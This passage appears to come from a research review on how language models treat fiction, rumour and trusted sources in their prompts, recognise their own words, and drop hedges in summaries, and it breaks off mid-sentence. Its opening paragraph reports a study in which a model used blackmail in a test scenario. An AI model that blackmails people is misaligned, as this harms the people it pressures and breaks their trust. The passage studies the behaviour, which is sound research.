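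If models blackmail because they take the scenario for a story, telling them it is real might change their behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger tried this with their version of Qwen3.6-27B. Without the added statement, the model used blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. With it, the number was 8, 13 or 20, depending on where the statement appeared in the prompt, so there was no clear change. The model rarely described the scenario as a test even without the statement, so there was little suspicion to remove. It could also have read the statement as part of the story.

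## How a model weighs fiction, rumour and record in its prompt

In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its search results to everyone in the US. Some users who asked how to keep cheese on a pizza read that they could "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce", as Fortune (2024) reported. 404 Media traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit post. Other users who asked Google how many rocks to eat read that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* matched that wording to a 2021 headline in The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

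The model had the search results in its prompt, and its summary about eating rocks linked to the page it had used, so the problem wasn't a forgotten source. Google explained in a blog post titled *AI Overviews* that it builds the summaries to show only information that top web results support. This should discourage the model from making things up, but it also means that a joke can become the answer if the search finds nothing better. Hardly anyone had asked Google about eating rocks before, and few serious pages discussed it. A geological software company had also republished the satire on its own website, so the web address suggested a serious source.

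Google responded by limiting satire, humour and user-written content in the summaries, which keeps some jokes away from the model but doesn't make it better at recognising them. In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote on his personal website that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, according to his article, which the Namibian Sun republished. They sometimes added that it might be a joke. Claude didn't treat the claim as true.

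AI Overviews have become more accurate overall. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of 4,326 searches where correct answers rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. Google disputes the study, which measured accuracy rather than how AI Overviews handle satire.

### An encyclopedia against a story

*The SMeL Test* studied this weakness under controlled conditions. GPT-4o wrote documents in the style of seven sources. From most to least trustworthy, these were Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction website, and rambling texts with no stated author or publisher. Each document was about an invented government agency, crime or natural disaster, so no model could already know the answers. The prompt labelled each document with its source and told the model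 being tested to discard the less trustworthy ones.

In one pair of documents, an encyclopedia entry gives a federal institute for disability services an annual budget of $11 billion. In the other, a piece of fan fiction, a mother hoping for help with her son's care recalls reading somewhere that the budget is $9.5 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that the encyclopedia gets such figures right 95% of the time and fan fiction 30% of the time, independently of each other. Since the figures differ, there are three possibilities:

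- Only the encyclopedia is right: 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665.
- Only the story is right: 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015.
- Both are wrong: 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035.

Dividing each number by their sum, 0.715, gives the encyclopedia a 93% chance of being right and the story a 2% chance. A reader with both documents should answer $11 billion. If they have only the story, they should say they don't know, because its figure is probably wrong.

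The test has three tasks. In one, the model sees a single unreliable document among 15 irrelevant web pages and should answer "I don't know". In another, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one. In the last, the two documents contain different facts, and the model has to write a factual summary without using the unreliable document. With fan fiction as the unreliable source and, where there was a second document, Britannica as the reliable one, the error rates were:

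| Model | Reasons before answering | Story alone | Story contradicts encyclopedia | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | No | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 91.8% | 25.5% | 35.2% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 98.3% | 4.2% | 26.2% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | Yes | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

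When given only the story, most models repeated its figure almost every time. Error rates were about as high for 4chan posts and unattributed texts, although Gemini's fell to 37% and 47% respectively. When the documents contradicted each other, picking a figure at random would have given 50% errors, so all the models used the source to some extent. Reddit posts misled them more than the other weak sources did. Even with Gemini, a Reddit post influenced 57% of summaries when the other document was from Britannica.

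When the researchers asked about the sources separately, every model could identify the better ones. The main finding is therefore that models can recognise a bad source and still copy from it. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it should use the story only if something else confirmed it. Nothing else confirmed it, but Gemini still wrote in its draft that the agency might offer grants, and its final summary named a grant programme found only in the story.

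The researchers conclude that reasoning narrows this gap on all three tasks. Their figures clearly support this only for contradictions, where writing out a comparison of two sources seems to help a great deal. Given a single unreliable document, o3 was wrong at least 99% of the time, whatever the source. On summaries, it did worse than GPT-4o in 11 of 12 pairings of sources.

The story-alone scores probably overstate how often the models accept fiction as fact. The prompt allowed only the answer or "I don't know", so the models couldn't reply that a character in a story mentions $9.5 billion. A model may have given the figure without treating it as true. The summaries didn't have this restriction, so the models could have named the source or left the claim out.

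The researchers also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted conflicting details such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Error rates were higher than with the synthetic documents, perhaps because both articles were written as news. GPT-4o had an error rate of 29% and Gemini 24%, but the researchers counted "I don't know" as an error, and Gemini gave that answer 22% of the time, so it seems to have rarely repeated the unreliable article. When they asked Gemini to explain one such reply, it identified Reuters as the more trustworthy source but still did not pick an answer.

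The order of the documents also affected some models. Llama 3.3 70B tended to favour the first document, while GPT-4o often favoured the last. When Wikipedia contradicted Reddit, GPT-4o was about 22 percentage points less accurate if Wikipedia came first.

### Which sources models trust

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) presented conflicting information as plain tables to remove differences in writing style. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The two tables in each prompt described the same invented person, building or event but differed in one value, such as a person's nationality. The model had to choose between the two values, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each.

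They asked every question with and without a named source for each table. The preference for the source of table A is

P(A's answer | sources named) − P(A's answer | no sources named).

When tables A and B give conflicting answers, the model's preference for a source is the change in the probability of A's answer once the sources are named. If naming a government agency as A's source and a social media user as B's raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.62, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without source labels removes any bias towards the answer itself. The researchers also swapped the order of the tables and averaged the results over 7,440 conflicts.

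Models favoured claims from government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Fiction was not among the source types tested. Models also gave more weight to newspapers with a large circulation and users with many followers, and preferred any named source to none. All the sources were invented, so these preferences reflect the type of source, not familiarity with its name.

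The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the answers showed a significantly stronger preference in the same direction as the models' behaviour, and in 38 a significant preference in the opposite direction. As in *The SMeL Test*, a model's answers about sources imperfectly predict how it uses them.

### Repetition by a weak source

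To test whether models distinguish independent agreement from repetition, Schuster and colleagues gave them conflicting tables from a government agency and a social media user. Adding an identical table from a second user shifted the models' preferences towards social media by an average of 34 points. When the first user's table appeared twice instead, the shift was 30 points. In both cases, all 13 models came to favour social media.

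The researchers then named two users as the source of a single table. This gave the models the same evidence as two separate tables, but the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government. Most of the effect therefore comes from seeing the same text twice, much as people find repeated statements more believable. A web search could easily repeat a rumour in this way by returning several copies of it.

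Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Finetuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 in conflicts between government and social media, even though it had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources.

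Gemma originally preferred government sources to social media by only 3.4 points. A model can rank sources sensibly but give the ranking so little weight that a duplicated paragraph outweighs it. These experiments also required models to answer without reasoning, and models seem to handle contradictions worst when they answer that way.

### The user, the document and the model's own knowledge

A model usually knows something about the subject of a real question already, and the user may have an opinion too. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, using multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. The prompt contained a claim from the user, a claim from a document, both, or neither, and each claim could be right or wrong.

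One study estimated how much each source of information multiplied the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, prior knowledge of the answer multiplied the odds by about 70. A correct claim from a document multiplied them by 10.5, and one from the user by 7.9. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set.

Training the models as assistants strengthened this preference. In the Llama family, the average ratio of user influence to document influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85. The preference nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced bare statements of an answer with more natural claims written for each question. Apparently, the content of a claim can reduce how much its source influences a model.

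Relying on documents is useful only if a model can reject the bad ones. Li and colleagues call most of the models they tested "impressionable". When a model's own answer was wrong and a source gave the right one, it switched 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the question set. When its own answer was right and the source was wrong, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time.

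Finetuning on examples with right, wrong and conflicting claims made Qwen3-8B keep more of its right answers when given wrong claims (67%, up from 18%) but accept fewer corrections (65%, down from 92%). The two shares would add up to about 100% for a model that followed right and wrong claims equally often. Qwen3-8B's sum rose from 110% to 132%, so it became better at telling right claims from wrong ones, but part of the change came from following all claims less often.

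### When a model follows a document against its own knowledge

Earlier studies differ on how readily models abandon what they learned in training. In one, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it, while in another they adopted the passage's answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations, or regimes, each with a different main influence on the model's behaviour.

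When the prompt contains only a document and a question, the weight a model gives the document depends mainly on the document's quality. This would explain why the two studies disagree. The first swapped a wrong name into a passage whose other details still fitted the right one, while the second used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer. When the document also competes with the model's own answer, for instance because the model has just given one, the weight depends mainly on how well the model knows the fact. When the instructions specify which source to use, they have the most influence.

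Jeripity Venkata tested the framework on five models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. A single sentence supplied a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. Wikipedia page views served as a measure of how well known each subject was. The models adopted the wrong answer at these rates:

| Model | Sentence and question only | After giving its own answer, obscure subjects | After giving its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
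|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

The last column comes from a separate test with 100 of the questions. When the instructions in that test told the models to use only the document, all five followed the sentence essentially every time.

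These models are newer than those in *The SMeL Test*, but by default most of them copied from the prompt about as readily. Claude and GPT-5.5 each followed the sentence 99% of the time even for famous subjects, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the copying. With the right instruction, however, they could almost always ignore the sentence while it was still in the prompt.

Llama was the exception, following the sentence only 72% of the time for famous subjects when given just the sentence and question. It seems to have reasoned from content, since some of the wrong answers it rejected were absurd, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

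Two details of the prompts complicate the results. In conversations where the model had already answered, the next message began with a warning that a new source disagreed. That warning could explain some of the resistance that Jeripity Venkata attributes to the model's earlier answer. The instruction for the model to use its own knowledge also included a note that the document might contain errors.

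### Testing the three regimes against the other results

The framework accounts for the hot-dog contest and the story-alone task, in which a model has one relevant text and no knowledge of its own to weigh against it. It also fits an experiment in which Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to rely only on its own knowledge. The share of right answers the model kept rose from 45% to 57%, a modest gain in line with the weaker effect of such instructions on Llama and DeepSeek.

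Other results from Li and colleagues fit less well. Their models often kept a right answer when the prompt contained a single wrong claim, whereas most of Jeripity Venkata's models almost always gave up the right answer in that situation. The difference may come from the questions, because a model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem but not who directed a film.

The prompts in *The SMeL Test* told models to discard untrustworthy sources, but this did not work as well as it should have if instructions were always the main influence. An instruction such as "use your own knowledge, not the document" identifies the text to ignore and another source to use, whereas an instruction to discard bad sources requires the model to work out which ones are bad. In the story-alone task, discarding the story also leaves "I don't know" as the only possible answer. Instructions may be powerful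 mainly when they specify which sources to ignore, so that the model doesn't have to work this out.

The framework also has no clear place for conflicts between two documents about something the model did not learn about in training. Jeripity Venkata groups conflicts between documents with those involving the model's own answer, because models tend to follow the document that matches what they learned in training. Schuster and colleagues' invented people and buildings match nothing the models learned, so which document the models followed depended on the named source and on repetition. A fuller account would have to include the kind of text each document is, which none of the three regimes includes. Jeripity Venkata's experiment presented the wrong answers as sentences with no source, so it did not test whether Claude or GPT-5.5 would follow a novel as readily as an atlas.

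### When the user is asking about the story

A model is sometimes wrong to ignore a supplied text. A student who pastes in the story about the disability institute and asks for its budget probably wants $9.5 billion, because the question is about the story. The same answer would be a mistake if a search engine had found the story and the user wanted to apply for a grant. Documents can also be right where the model is wrong, especially about events after its training ended. Google notes that forums often contain useful first-hand information, which a model trained to distrust everything informal would miss.

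A low rate of copying is therefore not enough to show that a model handles fiction well. A better test would include one question about what the text says and another about what is true. With only the story in the prompt, the model should give $9.5 billion as the figure the mother recalls, and say that it doesn't know the institute's real budget. A model that always copied or always refused would get only one of the two right. For the sailor's remark in the novel, the model should give the Atlantic as the sailor's answer and the Pacific as the true one.

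Jeripity Venkata's experiment comes close to this because it kept the same sentence in the prompt and changed the instructions. GPT-5.5 went from following the sentence every time to 6% of the time, so it can separate a text's claim from its own knowledge when the user specifies which to use. Most users don't specify, and when the question is ambiguous, the most useful reply gives both the figure and its origin, for example that a fan fiction character recalls a budget of $9.5 billion. The story-alone task would count that reply as an error.

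## Whether a model can tell its own words from those it was given

A long conversation contains the model's own earlier replies as well as the user's messages and documents. If a model guesses early on that the Atlantic is the largest ocean and later treats the guess as something the user told it, it is using its own error as evidence. Ranjan and colleagues tested for this confusion with a word-pair task that psychologists use to study reality monitoring in people.

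### The word-pair task

In each trial, the model receives a first word, such as "bed", with either a second word to copy or a blank to fill with a word of its own. It then rates how related the two words are, labels the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and rates its confidence in that label from 1 to 6.

The researchers tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. In the first experiment, the models judged whether each word was their own, either in the same reply or two turns later. They correctly identified all 1,728 of their own words, which is unsurprising because the blank was still in the context.

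Bias may also have raised the models' scores on their own words. In eight of the 12 combinations of model and format, the models leaned towards answering "internal", and a model that always gave that answer would score 100% on its own words. When the question came two turns later, the smallest Gemma labelled about half of the supplied words as its own. Llama 3.3 correctly identified 94% of supplied words in one format and 100% in the other.

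Some models also failed to copy the supplied word. The smallest Gemma wrote a different word in 63% of single-reply trials. These copying errors were the strongest predictor of a wrong judgment about a supplied word. But it's debatable whether those judgments were wrong, because a model that substitutes its own word and then answers "internal" has described what it did.

### After a delay

The second experiment was closer to the human version. The model worked through 10 or 20 pairs, half of each kind, before the researchers asked about any of them. It then saw only the first word of each pair and had to say whether the second word had been supplied or was its own. The researchers ran 200 conversations per model in each condition and gave feedback after every trial in half of the conditions.

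Overall accuracy was 66% for supplied words and 48% for self-generated ones. These averages combine two quite different patterns:

| Condition | Supplied words | Self-generated words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

With or without feedback, the models on average did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Without feedback, they mostly answered "external". One version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma misjudged every one of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations. With feedback, the models gave the two answers about equally often but were no more accurate.

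To separate bias from a real ability to tell the words apart, Ranjan and colleagues used a standard measure,

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of its own words that a model calls its own, F is the share of supplied words that it calls its own, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A model that calls 24% of both kinds its own gets 76% of the supplied words right, but its d′ is 0. Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ near 0. Llama 3.3 was the exception, at 2.0 after ten pairs and 1.6 after twenty. (A perfect score after ten pairs would be about 2.8.)

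Feedback raised Llama 3.3's score after ten pairs to 2.3, but lowered the smallest Gemma's to −0.95. A model with no information about the source can't be consistently wrong, so this Gemma must have detected some difference between the two kinds of word but swapped the labels. Feedback also made copying errors more common. The feedback on copied words stated that the last trial was "a perceived trial type", so the conversation already contained some of the information the later test asked for.

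The models' confidence barely predicted whether they were right. On the six-point scale, their confidence averaged only 0.001 points higher for correct judgments than for incorrect ones. It was 0.06 points higher for correct judgments when the models received no feedback, and 0.06 points lower when they did.

Llama 3.3 became more accurate with feedback, and its confidence became more informative when only supplied words were considered. Across all words, its confidence seemed to get worse. With feedback on ten pairs, a correct judgment outranked an incorrect one in confidence only about 34% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. However, this figure leaves out conversations in which Llama made no mistakes, and it mostly reflects different levels of confidence for its own words and for supplied ones.

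### How the pattern compares with people's

Garrison and colleagues found that people also tend to mistake their own words for ones they were given. Ranjan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were as confident in their wrong judgments about imagined words as in their right ones.

The resemblance to people is limited. People remember a word better when they come up with it themselves. Garrison's participants recognised 90% of the pairs they had completed and 83% of those they had received whole. The models didn't need to remember the words, because the words were still in the conversation. Closely related words also often cause false memories in people, who think of them with little effort and so keep little memory of having done so. In the models, relatedness had almost no effect on judgments of source.

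Feedback seems to help people more than it helps models. *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2024) reports that people made better judgments about imagined words, and assessed those judgments better, when they got feedback on accuracy rather than speed. The models gained 18 points on their own words but lost 20 on supplied ones.

Ranjan and colleagues attribute the advantage for supplied words to richer perceptual detail, as in Johnson's theory. That is hard to accept here, since both kinds of word reached the model as plain text. The model may instead have misunderstood the question. The test displayed the first word of each pair, which was always a supplied word, so a model that took the question to be about the displayed word would answer "external" every time. The instructions are convoluted enough to make that mistake plausible.

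### How far the result extends

All six models are well behind the leading models of 2026, and they had to reply with just a label and a confidence rating, without first writing out their reasoning. A stronger model could presumably find the original pair in the conversation and check whether it contained a blank. The task therefore depends less on memory than on whether a model looks back and uses what it finds.

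The models may not have been able to see all of the words. The researchers left the amount of text a model can see at the default of their software, Ollama. According to Ollama's *Context length*, that default is between about 4,000 and 256,000 tokens, depending on the computer's graphics memory. If the limit was at the low end, the longest conversations with feedback might not have fitted, in which case the models would not have seen the earliest pairs.

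Newer models can sometimes tell their own words from those they were given. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of the passages that someone else had inserted into its replies and that went against its usual preferences. It never disowned text it had written. Recognising their own writing outside a conversation seems harder for models. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models had written a text did little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

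Real conversations also have more than two sources. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) describes a wider test, in which a model must identify whether a piece of information came from the user, the assistant, a tool or a retrieved document. This test still covers only information the model encounters while it is working, not what it learned in training.

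### Reading the source from activations

Researchers can also look for the source of an answer without asking the model. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's weights, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

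It is hard to get examples where the source of a model's answer is certain. Brink and colleagues started with 20,000 Wikipedia passages and picked out names and terms in each. For a passage about the Battle of Evesham, they would test with three different prompts whether the model could name the king of England at the time, Henry III. If it succeeded on any of them, they removed every mention of him from the passage, so that the model had to supply the name from its weights. If it failed on all three, they left his name in the passage and removed a different one. Either way, the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with the king's name.

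This gave about 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model. The main probe classified a weighted average of the activations from all the model's layers, using weights it learned. Its macro-F1, which averages performance on the two classes and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.92 at the first word of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording contained some information about the source, but far too little to explain the probe's score.

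On other sets of questions, the probe was right 92% to over 99% of the time when an accompanying passage contained the answer, and 96% to over 99% of the time when there was no passage.

*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* had earlier trained a probe on prompts that contradicted what the model had learned. Brink and colleagues object that such a probe may detect how the model handles a contradiction instead of where its answer came from. Their own probe was trained without contradictions, but it scored 0.77 to 0.81 on those prompts, against 0.64 to 0.76 for the earlier probe.

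### What the probe might be detecting

In the training examples, the model always answered from its weights when it already knew the fact and from the prompt when it didn't, so the probe might have learned to detect familiar facts. Brink and colleagues tested this with questions the model could answer from memory or from the passage. The probe classed 87% of those answers as coming from the prompt, so it wasn't just detecting familiarity. When the researchers paired facts the model knew with irrelevant passages, the probe classed 92% of the answers as coming from the weights, so it wasn't just detecting the presence of a passage either.

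A third possibility, harder to dismiss, is that the probe learned to detect whether the answer appeared in the passage, since in training it appeared only when the prompt was the source. Brink and colleagues tested this with unrelated passages that happened to contain the right word. The probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and that of a more complex, nonlinear probe fell to 54%, close to chance. The probe therefore seems to rely partly on the word's presence, which could also account for some of the 87%. However, the model may sometimes have actually taken the word from the unrelated passage, and the researchers didn't verify that every passage was irrelevant.

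The probe scored only 0.37 to 0.63 on contradictory prompts about companies and their products, apparently because its training examples included almost no facts of that kind. It also works poorly when an answer doesn't contain a clear name or term, and each model needs its own probe.

Models made more mistakes when they used the wrong source. Errors rose by up to about 70% when a model needed its own knowledge but relied on an irrelevant passage, and by about 30% when it needed the passage but relied on its own knowledge. Many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source.

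If a user pasted in a page of the sailor's novel and the model answered "Atlantic", a probe like this could help show whether the answer came from the page. If the model had learned the error in training, the probe would show only that the answer came from the weights, not whether the original source was a novel or a friend's bad guess.

### A signal that may not reach the answer

The probes suggest that a model's activations carry information about the source of an answer as the model produces it. The word-pair results show that several models can't reliably report a source later. Together, these findings are consistent with models having the information but failing to use it. They don't establish this, because the two studies used different models, Brink and colleagues didn't ask their models where the answers came from, and Ranjan and colleagues didn't examine activations.

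The two tasks are similar. When a model fills in a blank, the word comes from its weights, and when it copies a supplied word, the word comes from the prompt. A probe like Brink's might well distinguish the two cases at that moment. By the time of the delayed test, both words are in the prompt, so the model would have to tell them apart using the blank or whatever its earlier activations preserve.

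Work on individual models gives better evidence that a model's signal of authorship can differ from what it reports. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how certain models were about the next word while reading various texts. Each of five models was most certain when reading its own writing. Llama 3.1 70B showed this effect only after its training as an assistant, and the effect appeared without anyone asking it about authorship.

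When asked, the same Llama could also report that someone else had written the start of its answer, by comparing the answer's topic with the one it had planned while reading the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check of intentions against output. When G. and Lindsey altered Llama's activations to change its report, the part of the alteration along the directions tracking certainty and surprise had no effect, and the rest reproduced the full change. So the report didn't use the signal that affected the model's certainty, but it was still often right because the model had other information to draw on.

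A more deliberate example is the model that Sutradhar and Roger trained not to name the prompt as its source.

A direct test would be to train probes on models doing the word-pair task, both when they write each word and when they later judge it. If the probe worked at the first point but not the second, the model would have lost the information or failed to retrieve it for the later judgment. If the probe worked at both points but the model still answered wrongly, it would have failed to report information it had, which training might fix. Software could also use the probe's output instead of the model's answer. Brink and colleagues suggest using a probe this way to detect when a model has ignored a retrieved document, so that the system can check the answer or search again.

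## Speculation, stated confidence and calibration

Novelists rarely mark a particular sentence as invented, but careful writers do mark their guesses. In "The Atlantic may be the largest ocean", the word "may" marks the claim as uncertain. When such a sentence is in a model's prompt, the model doesn't need to remember or infer the claim's status, yet models often drop the marker. Models also state claims with their own degree of confidence, which researchers can measure more easily than memory for a source and which might partly substitute for that memory.

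### How a sentence marks a guess

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim. Hedges include modal verbs such as "may" and "could", and verbs such as "suggest" and "appear", which let a writer report evidence without committing to a conclusion.

A sentence that attributes a claim to someone can be true even when the claim is false. "She believes the Atlantic is the largest ocean" is true if she believes it, even though the Pacific is larger. A reader who drops "she believes" is left with a false claim. Attribution can also strengthen a claim, as "according to the atlas" does.

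A missing hedge is more informative in some fields than in others. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model judged that hedges were nearly universal in most fields but less common in one journal on fractals and another on electronics, perhaps because mathematical results need fewer. Informal hedges seem easier to lose than formal ones. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summaries of the transcripts lost mainly conversational hedges, which made the formal ones relatively more prominent.

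### From a paper to a summary

Suppose a paper reports, "In 40 sailors, our data suggest that ginger may have reduced seasickness." A summary might shorten this to "Ginger may reduce seasickness", which omits the 40 sailors and turns a past result into a general one. A news story might then read "Scientists have found that ginger reduces seasickness", which replaces "suggest" with "found" and drops "may". The paper never made that claim, and a model trained only on the news story would have no sign that the researchers were unsure.

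*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which a chest X-ray report mentioned chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

A summary can also overstate a finding that was originally stated without hedges. One trial concluded that two particular doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. That phrase leaves out the doses, the placebo comparison and the time period, and adds a claim about safety that the original conclusion didn't make.

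The dulaglutide example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without any quantity, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad conclusion to begin with. These are the shares for summaries of the same abstracts:

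| Model | Simple request for a summary | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people told not to think of a pink elephant, though they haven't tested that explanation. They recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew a broad conclusion in 40% of its summaries, twice the share in the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

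Three of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles that experts had summarised for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have drawn broad conclusions more often than these experts did.

Much of this measure depends on grammar. It counts changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" as overgeneralising. The models' broad claims also often kept words like "suggests" or "may". The results are therefore better evidence that models widen the scope of findings than that they remove doubt.

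### Newer models and a more direct measure

Belem and colleagues measured the loss of expressed uncertainty more directly. They had models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrite them for newspaper readers or patients. They then used GPT-5.4 mini to judge which version expressed more certainty. People agree only weakly on such judgments, but GPT-5.4 mini matched the average opinion of 129 people better than a typical individual did.

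In the newspaper task, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the certainty of 50% of the findings and lowered it for 20%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised it for 32% and lowered it for 24%. GPT-5.4 lowered it more often than it raised it, 31% to 15%. Newspaper versions written by people changed the certainty in only about 24% of cases, though they were written under different conditions.

Small changes can add up when a model rewrites its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite.

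The two studies disagree about remedies. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions when they set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. In Belem and colleagues' experiments, models changed the level of certainty more often at a temperature of zero, usually raising it. In the later study, telling models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty cut the share of altered paraphrases from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases were then about equally common, so they roughly balanced on average, but someone reading an altered sentence would still get the wrong level of certainty. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, since a sentence can become broader without sounding more certain.

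Belem and colleagues tested whether models drop "may" when they already believe a claim. They asked the models about each finding, and the models' beliefs had almost no relationship to how they changed the finding's certainty. So a confident summary isn't good evidence that the model is confident. The model may just be following news-writing conventions, or a habit of sounding decisive that it learned in later training.

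The text that future models learn from may also be losing its hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into wide use. This could be because models edit out researchers' caution, but writing habits may have changed for other reasons.

### How models respond to statements of belief

Another question is how much a hedged or attributed claim should affect a model's answer. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) phrased false claims in 19 ways, such as "London might be the capital of France" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They then asked models whether London was the capital and whether Paris was. They analysed 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using only facts that each model got right without the false claim.

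Their measure is the context-following rate,

C / (C + M),

where C is the number of times a model adopts the false claim and M the number of times it keeps the answer from its memory. If a model adopts 40 of 100 claims, keeps its own answer for 40 and contradicts itself on the rest, the rate is 40/80, or 50%.

Models followed weakly worded claims and reports of someone's belief significantly less than average, as they should. They also followed questions and counterfactuals less. But they followed claims phrased as commands ("Remember that...") or addressed to a small child ("Okay sweetie, so...") more than average, though neither phrasing adds evidence. They also followed appeals to authority and formally worded claims more. Hearsay was in neither the less-followed nor the more-followed group, although "I've heard that" should be a clear warning that a claim may be unreliable.

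Claims beginning with "Suppose" were among the more persuasive, but that result is ambiguous because a person asked to suppose that London is the capital of France might well answer the next question within the supposition. The rankings also don't show how large the differences are. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less overall, and in Gemma the differences between kinds of wording grew with size, so larger models may be more sensitive to how a claim is expressed.

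The opposite mistake is refusing to accept that someone holds a belief just because the belief is false. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, with questions in which a speaker states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. In one, the speaker says they believe that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, but GPT-4o replied that this couldn't be determined.

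The models confirmed in 92% of cases that the speaker held the belief when it was true, but in only 54% when it was false. When the false belief belonged to someone else, they were correct 81% of the time. In the cases they got wrong, the models answered whether the claim was true, though the user had asked about belief. Suzgun and colleagues see this as a failure to separate belief from fact. It may also reflect training to correct users' errors, because the question is odd and a model could take it as a request to check the claim. That would explain why the models did better with third parties, who aren't there to be corrected.

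### Measuring confidence

Calibration compares a model's confidence with its results. For all the claims a model states with confidence c, the gap is

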